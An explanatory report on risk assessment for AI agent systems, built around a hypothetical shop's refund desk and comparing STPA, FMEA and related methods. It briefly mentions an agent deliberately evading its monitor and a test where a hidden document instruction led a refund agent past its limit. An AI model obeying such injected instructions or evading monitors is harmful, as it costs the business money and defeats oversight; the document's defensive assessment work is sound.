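|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarm rules that never find anything, and review rules stay the same as the workload grows | To shorten queues, managers raise the £500 limit and audit fewer claims |
| Model swap | A new model behaves differently overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one | A new planning agent words its orders differently, and the monitor misses split payments |
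| Codebase saturation | The agent's code, tests and documents become the standard for judging its later work | Past approvals become the test for new versions |
| Rationale-anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation and checks the code against it instead of judging the code independently | The approver reads the planning agent's recommendation before the letter |

Correlated drift and model swaps leave safeguards calibrated for conditions that no longer exist. Saturation and anchored review make safeguards depend on the agent they are supposed to check. Correlated drift is especially hard to notice in a risk register, because the same pressure weakens several safeguards at once through changes that each look reasonable.

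*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives some independent support for the last pattern, citing a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But the lack of operational data is a bigger weakness here than in the rest of Carlucci and colleagues' study, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitor.

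At the refund desk, the assessor can watch the approver work for a few days in a quiet week and a busy one to see whether letters get less attention as the queue grows.

### Count what happens before anyone can act

A monitor can be accurate and still report too late. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, Anthropic and OpenAI described checking their agents' sessions after they ended, so a warning could arrive after a reviewer had accepted the code.

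The refund desk handles 200 claims an hour, so if a check takes 30 minutes to report, 100 decisions worth £12,000 go through in that time. If managers then take another 30 minutes to stop the payments, the total doubles to £24,000. This is the amount at risk, not the expected loss. At a 12% error rate, about £2,900 of it would be wrong, but a sudden fault could affect the full amount.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives a formula for the benefit of monitoring. Let *d* be the chance that the monitor detects a failure, *t* the chance that someone then acts in time, and *c* the chance that the action contains the failure. The share of harm that remains is

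1 − dtc

If *d* is 90%, *t* is 50% and *c* is 80%, monitoring prevents 36% of the harm and leaves 64%. Perfect detection would still leave 60%, whereas raising *t* to 90% would leave about 35%, so the shop would gain more from a faster response than from a better detector. The formula assumes that the failures people contain would have been as harmful as those they don't contain. If the monitor catches mostly harmless mistakes, more harm remains than the formula gives.

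### Turn assumptions into indicators

Every assessment depends on assumptions, and the map of the refund desk lists several. For each one, the assessor asks what the shop would see if that assumption stopped being true. The thresholds below are invented.

| Assumption | Indicator | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| A large refund arrives as one payment | Share of orders with several payments | It doubles from its launch level |
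| The form holds every fact that affects the amount | Audited claims with a relevant fact missing from the form | More than 1% |
| The approver reads each letter in full | Planted errors that the approver catches | Fewer than nine in ten |
| Only checked decisions guide later ones | Precedents that nobody has compared with the courier's records | Any that the planning agent has used |
| Managers can stop the desk quickly | Time from alarm to last payment in a drill | More than ten minutes |
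| Refusals are correct | Audited refusals that the desk should have paid | More than two points above launch |

The shop should set the thresholds before it sees the results and name someone who must respond. Otherwise people may be tempted to explain away an unwelcome figure or raise the threshold. The assessor also has to look for changes that would make an indicator misleading. For example, the share of orders with several payments might fall because customers have started sending separate claims on different days.

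Carlucci and colleagues suggest that AI developers track how much agent activity their monitoring covers, how long staff take to respond to alerts, how the volume of agent-written code compares with reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Some of these figures would help attackers, so the researchers recommend publishing summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence.

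*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests further measurements for errors that persist. For contamination, for example, an assessor would record how long a bad entry stays in memory, how often agents use it and whether anyone retracts it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent's memory with a trusted record. At the refund desk, the sales and courier records could be that trusted record.

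### Use near misses before they become losses

A near miss is an event that would have caused a loss if one more safeguard had failed. The payment tool records one each time it holds a refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above what the shop owes. The planning agent has already made the mistake, and only the check on order totals has stopped the refund.

Suppose the tool correctly holds 16 such orders a day at launch and 41 a day ten weeks later. The shop may have lost almost nothing in either week, but the planning agent's mistakes have more than doubled. If the check fails to stop 5% of them, losses rise from about one order a day to two. The shop should find out why the number of held orders is rising, even if the check is stopping nearly all the mistakes.

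A falling number is harder to interpret, because the planning agent may have improved or the check may have stopped working. Planting one overpayment a day would help the shop tell which. Staff reports have a similar problem, because people may stop reporting near misses if nobody responds or they expect blame.

Under Srivastava's suggested defaults, an organisation that sees repeated near misses must fix the problem before extending the system's use. The person who investigates a serious failure must reproduce it, and a separate team must verify the repair. Every investigation must also change the evaluation, for example by adding a test. In the chair example, the shop would add orders with replaced items to the tests that every new planning agent must pass.

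### Decide which changes require reassessment

The shop cannot repeat the whole assessment after every change, but it should reassess the affected parts whenever it adds or replaces one of the following:

- **A model.** Its mistakes, and the way it responds to safeguards, may differ from those of the old one.
- **A tool.** It may offer another way to pay money, such as store credit, that bypasses the check on order totals.
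- **A permission.** An agent that could only order payments might now be able to change the records that the check relies on.
- **A data source.** It may contain errors or give an attacker a way in.
- **A user group.** Business customers might order 50 chairs at a time, which would make split payments far more common.

A change in the volume of work or a new policy, such as a longer returns period, can matter as much as a change in the software.

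R-BED, published in November 2026, is one proposal for deciding how much of an assessment to repeat after a system changes. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Someone rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change as a patch, minor or major. Srivastava's default table then gives the response for each combination of ratings.

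| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A person reviews the evidence | Repeat the test | The evidence is invalid |
| Relevant | No action | Review | Repeat the test |
| Peripheral | No action | No action | Review |

Srivastava gives the hypothetical example of a shop's refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, an instruction hidden in a document led the agent to order a refund above its limit. The shop then added a separate check outside the model, and none of 60 attempts to force an excessive refund succeeded. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, so the shop allowed only a 30-day pilot covering 5% of customer requests. A major change to the model would invalidate this test result but not the evidence about unrelated components.

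This approach would save the refund desk a lot of unnecessary testing, but it can miss the desk's gradual drift. If the shop classed each weekly retraining as a patch, it would never have to repeat a test, even as 26 patches raised the error rate from 1% to 12%. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not model accumulated patches and advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change. The shop could do this by comparing each version with the last one it tested fully, rather than with the previous week's.

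The evidence for R-BED is thin. Srivastava says that most of its components are standard practice, its example is synthetic, and nobody has validated the framework empirically. Seven hypotheses remain untested, including whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost and whether the proposed monitoring priorities prevent more harm than the alternatives. The dependency table is a useful checklist, but nobody yet knows whether organisations that adopt R-BED make better decisions.

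### Limit the harm that monitoring misses

Slowing the system gives people time to respond. If the check takes 30 minutes and managers can stop payments within another 10, the shop could hold every payment for 40 minutes. It could then cancel a faulty batch before any money left, though customers would wait a little longer. Limiting the number or value of payments per hour would also give people time to respond. Neither measure would stop slow drift, because a planning agent that pays 3% of claims wrongly looks normal over 40 minutes.

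Separating components weakens the feedback. The shop could use independently checked claims for part of the training data. If these claims made up a fifth of the examples and cut carried-over mistakes by a fifth, the weekly growth factor would fall from 1.1 to 0.88 and the error rate from 1% to about 0.04% in 26 weeks. With a tenth, the factor would be 0.99, barely below the level of 1 above which errors grow. The claims used to test new versions should also stay out of the training data.

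Some designers want software to adjust the safeguards as well. In *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems*, Vogel and Langendörfer (2025) argue that existing frameworks mostly adapt after incidents or at periodic reviews. Their conceptual proposal has one layer that adjusts protective measures in near real time and another that learns from the results over longer periods. At the refund desk, software that adjusted the £500 limit could respond faster than a manager. But it would also be a new controller with its own feedback loop, so the assessor would have to add it to the map.

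The shop can also make actions easier to undo. R-BED sorts actions into those with no outside effect (at the refund desk, perhaps drafting a decision), those the system can reverse automatically (holding a payment), those that take effort or compensation to reverse (sending a refund), and those nobody can reverse (leaking a customer's address). The harder an action is to reverse, the stronger the case for requiring approval beforehand.

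Restoring an earlier version of the planning agent helps only if the shop picks the right one. When the alarm sounds in week 12, restoring the week 11 version reduces the error rate only from 3.1% to 2.9%. The shop has to restore the last version that passed a full test against outside records, and clear the bad precedents from the memory before that version reads them.

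## Judge whether the assessment can be relied on

Most of the refund desk's tests and alarms exist because somebody thought of a scenario they should catch. Before the shop's managers rely on the assessment, they should ask whether methods such as STPA find dangers that methods requiring less work miss, and whether this assessor has used the method well. Several research teams have examined the first question by applying different methods to the same system.

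### Comparisons on the same system

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and split them into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system, using a different method on each system, with two hours for each analysis. The table gives the averages.

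| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA's share of the requirements was over a third larger than FMEA's, and the work took about a quarter longer. But the shares in the first column add up to 100%, and they would add up to more if the groups had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each one only once. The column therefore seems to measure how much each group wrote down. The students were also beginners, and those using STPA needed nearly all of their two hours, so the time limit may have cut their work short.

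Experienced analysts found less difference between the methods. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) examined a car system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had applied STPA in an earlier study. Another, with 20 years' experience in industry, then applied FMEA without seeing those results. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, making 30 different hazards in total. The researchers judged that both methods took about the same time, although nobody timed the work precisely.

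STPA gave more detailed causes, and two of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components. FMEA found no interaction hazard that STPA had missed. But only FMEA found eight other hazards, including a failed switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker posing as a measuring device. A manufacturer that replaced FMEA with STPA could have missed all eight.

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried STPA on a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Loviisa, a nuclear plant in Finland. Engineers had already used FMEA and a separate study of human error to identify 40 ways for components to fail and four operator errors. STPA found all of these and described the operator errors in more detail. For example, an operator might follow the wrong procedure and connect the pump to an empty tank. Koivisto still concluded that STPA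 seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time. However, the cooling system has no automatic control, so it was a poor test of STPA, which is good at finding software interactions.

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues describe three one-day workshops they ran in 2021 on driverless trucks, automated coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant. At each workshop, eight or nine people from the industry tried STPA, a version of FMEA, a guided discussion of hazards called HAZID, and a method that examines how people make decisions. All four methods produced similar information, and the researchers concluded that none was enough alone. But participants had only about 75 minutes for each method, and they always used STPA last, when they could reuse ideas from the other three.

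Studies by people who helped to develop STPA are more favourable. Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, compared STPA with FMEA on a radiotherapy machine and found more causes with STPA. In one scenario, no part of the machine fails, but the operator treats the wrong patient because someone with a similar-sounding name answers "yes" when asked to confirm who they are. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, introduced STPA to about 60 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The staff used it to find real design flaws that teams using older methods had overlooked.

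John Thomas, who worked on both studies, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Independent comparisons therefore deserve more weight, though his involvement doesn't make the results wrong. Some support comes from outside the group. In 2014, Teikari reviewed STPA for the Finnish research centre VTT, along with fault trees, FMEA and hazard and operability studies, the last of which look for ways a process could deviate from its design. Teikari noted that STPA had found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. Overall, the evidence supports using STPA alongside a component-level method more strongly than using it instead of one.

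### What a longer list proves

If one method finds a real danger that another missed, the second analysis was incomplete. The number of entries on each list is much weaker evidence of completeness, because it depends on how the analyst words them. Sulaman and colleagues report 13 shared hazards and nine that only STPA found, but their list of matches shows 11 found only by STPA. The figures differ because two broad hazards on the STPA list each match two narrower ones on the FMEA list. Koivisto also found that the number of scenarios depended heavily on how willing the analyst was to combine similar causes. At the refund desk, an analyst could count overpaying for chairs and overpaying for lamps as one scenario or two.

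A long list can also consist mostly of trivial or impossible events. A better test is whether an analysis predicts what later goes wrong. Leveson and Thomas report something close to this from some evaluations, in which only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. This would be strong evidence if it held up across many accidents. To judge it, a reader would need to know how many accidents there were, how the evaluators chose them, and how many other scenarios each method produced. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Sulaman and colleagues, and Koivisto compared analyses with one another and not with later incidents.

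In a study supported by the NRC, researchers tested a related kind of method, used to estimate human error, by comparing predictions with what crews did in a simulated nuclear control room. The shop could do something similar by dating its list of scenarios and checking each later near miss against it. If seven of the first ten near misses match a scenario on the list, the assessor failed to foresee three. A scenario that never happens isn't necessarily a false alarm, since the assessment may have led someone to prevent it.

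### What applications to AI have added

Research has mostly shown that people can apply these methods to AI. Rismani and colleagues were able to apply the four steps of STPA, with some adjustments, to the three AI systems they studied. Applications of STPA to frontier AI also suggest that it can identify causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss. But neither Rismani and colleagues nor Carlucci and colleagues ran a component-level method on the same system, so we don't know how many of their findings a less laborious method would have produced.

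*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) does include a comparison, but only between two versions of STPA. The extended version, DeepSTPA, also maps how developers build a system's learned parts and what each one does in operation. It found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complicated and took longer. The paper calls the extra hazards unsurprising, because mapping more control actions leads to finding more unsafe ones. What the assessor includes on the map, such as the refund desk's retraining, may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

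### Different analysts reach different results

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety professionals analysed a fatal collision between an automated Uber test car and a pedestrian, and did so again four weeks later. They used three methods, including CAST, the version of STAMP for investigating accidents. Agreement was only weak to moderate, both between each person's two attempts and between different people, although different people agreed more with each other when they used CAST. Everyone sorted the same list of causes, which the researchers supplied, so people who had to find the causes themselves might agree even less. Tests of STPA itself have also found weak to moderate reliability.

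Carlucci and colleagues respond to this criticism by saying that the methods allow an analyst's judgements to be audited, but this helps only if somebody audits them. Working in teams may help more. Thomas and colleagues report that a small team with varied backgrounds can reach consistent results, though their evidence comes from workshop exercises and participants' feedback. They also report that NRC staff had no criteria for judging whether a person was competent to do STPA.

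Another option is to combine separate analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using a related method performed poorly, but that their pooled results were much better. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as real findings. But when an expert reviewed the apparent false alarms in Dallat and Salmon's study, some looked like credible risks. The shop should therefore combine two analysts' lists before deleting anything, then check each entry.

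### The work is slow and has no obvious end

For the insulin system in their study, Rismani and colleagues met monthly with two researchers for eight months. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods in the evaluations they describe. The students' times suggest that STPA is slower, but the students were beginners working on small exercises. The shop can't use either result to work out how long its own analysis should take.

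Some of the disagreement may come from how far analysts refine causes. Sulaman and colleagues cite an argument by Fleming and others that an STPA analyst can stop refining a cause after finding an effective safeguard against it. At the refund desk, the check on order totals means the assessor need not list every fact that a form could omit, but the assessor still has to examine how the check could fail.

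A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* points out that FMEA and fault trees have no reliable way to check that an analysis is complete, though the contributor would still rather improve existing methods gradually than learn a whole new model of accidents. STPA has a partial check because step three has a fixed number of questions (40 for the refund desk), but the search for causes in step four has no such limit.

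Two analysts can roughly estimate what they have missed by using a formula that biologists use to count animals. If the first analyst finds n₁ scenarios, the second finds n₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one analyst finds 20 scenarios at the refund desk, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30. The analysts have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three scenarios were on both lists, the estimate would be 100 and they should keep looking.

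The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. But both analysts will find the obvious scenarios and may both miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher than the formula's estimate. The analysts also have to agree on what counts as one scenario before they compare lists.

### The results carry no probabilities

STPA has no built-in way to rank dangers. Koivisto considers this a problem for an existing system, because engineers probably can't remove every danger. FMEA usually includes a ranking, but its scores can be misleading. In Sulaman and colleagues' analysis, the analyst rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. The attacker posing as a measuring device scored 15 (5 × 1 × 3), while the failed switch to manual braking scored 80 (5 × 4 × 4).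 The researchers warn that the attacker's low score is misleading.

STPA can still contribute to an estimate. Thomas and colleagues describe it as a way to answer "what can go wrong?", the first of the three questions in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk. The assessor can then estimate likelihood where there is evidence. Nuclear researchers have also put unsafe control actions from STPA into fault trees, which can include probabilities. This doesn't settle whether anyone should estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, but the shop can count most of its own failures.

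### "Emergence" can hide a lack of detail

An engineer can test and repair a risk when the assessment names the components, the conditions and the result. The statement "harm may emerge from complex interactions between agents" is too vague for this. A usable version would be "When the courier has replaced some items and each item costs less than £500, the form omits the replacements, the planning agent orders one payment per item, and the shop overpays." An engineer can then add the replacements to the form and see whether the shop still overpays.

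The reviewer should ask for this level of detail in every finding about an interaction. If the assessor cannot provide it, the concern may still be reasonable, but it should be included in the allowance for unidentified scenarios, not rated as a specific risk.

### Language models can speed up the search

A language model can generate scenarios much faster than a person can, but people still have to check them. The first scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues wrote with a model's help were too detailed to work with. In Liang and colleagues' security study, over half of the gaps a model flagged were false alarms.

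Omissions are harder to notice than false alarms. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, which uses a smoke alarm as its example, warns of an "illusion of completeness", because a long, fluent list of scenarios can look like a finished analysis. It recommends that the language model suggest scenarios and that engineers check each one against the control structure, asking whether the components exist, whether the system can reach the state described, whether the control path is real and whether the action breaks a constraint.

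Suppose a model generates a scenario in which the refund desk's approver wrongly upholds a refusal. The map shows that the approver never sees refusals, so this cannot happen as described. But the check also reveals that nobody reviews refusals, which is a real problem. An engineer who deleted the scenario as a mistake would miss this problem.

The paper argues from its example and does not measure how well a model performs. It suggests measuring how many known hazards a model finds, how many false ones it adds and how long experts take to check them. As a small first trial, the shop could give a model the desk's description without the chairs example and see whether it finds the overpayment. The shop should also use a different model from the one the planning agent uses, to reduce the risk that both miss the same hazards.

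### A reviewer's checklist

Someone other than the assessor should review the finished assessment. The reviewer first traces each loss to a scenario, a requirement and a test. At the refund desk, the reviewer finds that most of the effort has gone into overpayments.

| Loss | Scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: The shop pays money it does not owe | The form omits replacements, and the planning agent splits the payment | The payment tool holds any payment above what the shop owes on the order | Four test orders, including the chairs and the lamps |
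| L2: A customer does not get money the shop owes | The planning agent refuses a valid claim, and nobody reviews the refusal | Missing | Missing |
| L3: A customer's personal details reach someone with no right to them | Missing | Missing | Missing |

For L2, the shop could require someone with the power to reverse refusals to review every refusal that a customer disputes. To test this, an engineer makes the desk refuse 20 valid claims, disputes all 20 refusals and counts how many claims the desk then pays. For L3, a possible scenario is that the memory stores customers' addresses and an outside engineer who maintains it can read them. The requirement would be that the memory keeps no personal details. To test this, the tester puts an invented address in a claim and later searches the memory for it.

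The reviewer then checks how the assessor has handled assumptions, untested combinations and disagreements. The entries in the last column are invented.

| What to check | What the reviewer should reject | What an adequate entry looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption has a date and an owner | "The courier's records are reliable" | "The courier records every replacement within a day. Checked on 1 December by the delivery manager, who will check again in March or when the courier changes its software" |
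| The assessment names the combinations left untested | "We tested all the main combinations" | "We have not tested a new planning agent during a week when the approver is overloaded, or a refund combined with a reversed card payment" |
| The assessment records where a second analyst differed | "A colleague reviewed the map and agreed" | "The second analyst treated the courier as a controller and found that a late replacement report could cause an overpayment. We added a test" |

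Finally, the assessment must state a result that would stop deployment. The shop might decide that the desk will not go live if it overpays even once in 300 varied test orders that include replaced items. If the desk overpays on 1% of such orders, this rule has about a 95% chance of stopping it. The rule also has about a 25% chance of stopping a desk that overpays on only 0.1%. Before testing, the managers should decide whether they accept the risk of delaying such a desk, and name who has the authority to stop the launch.
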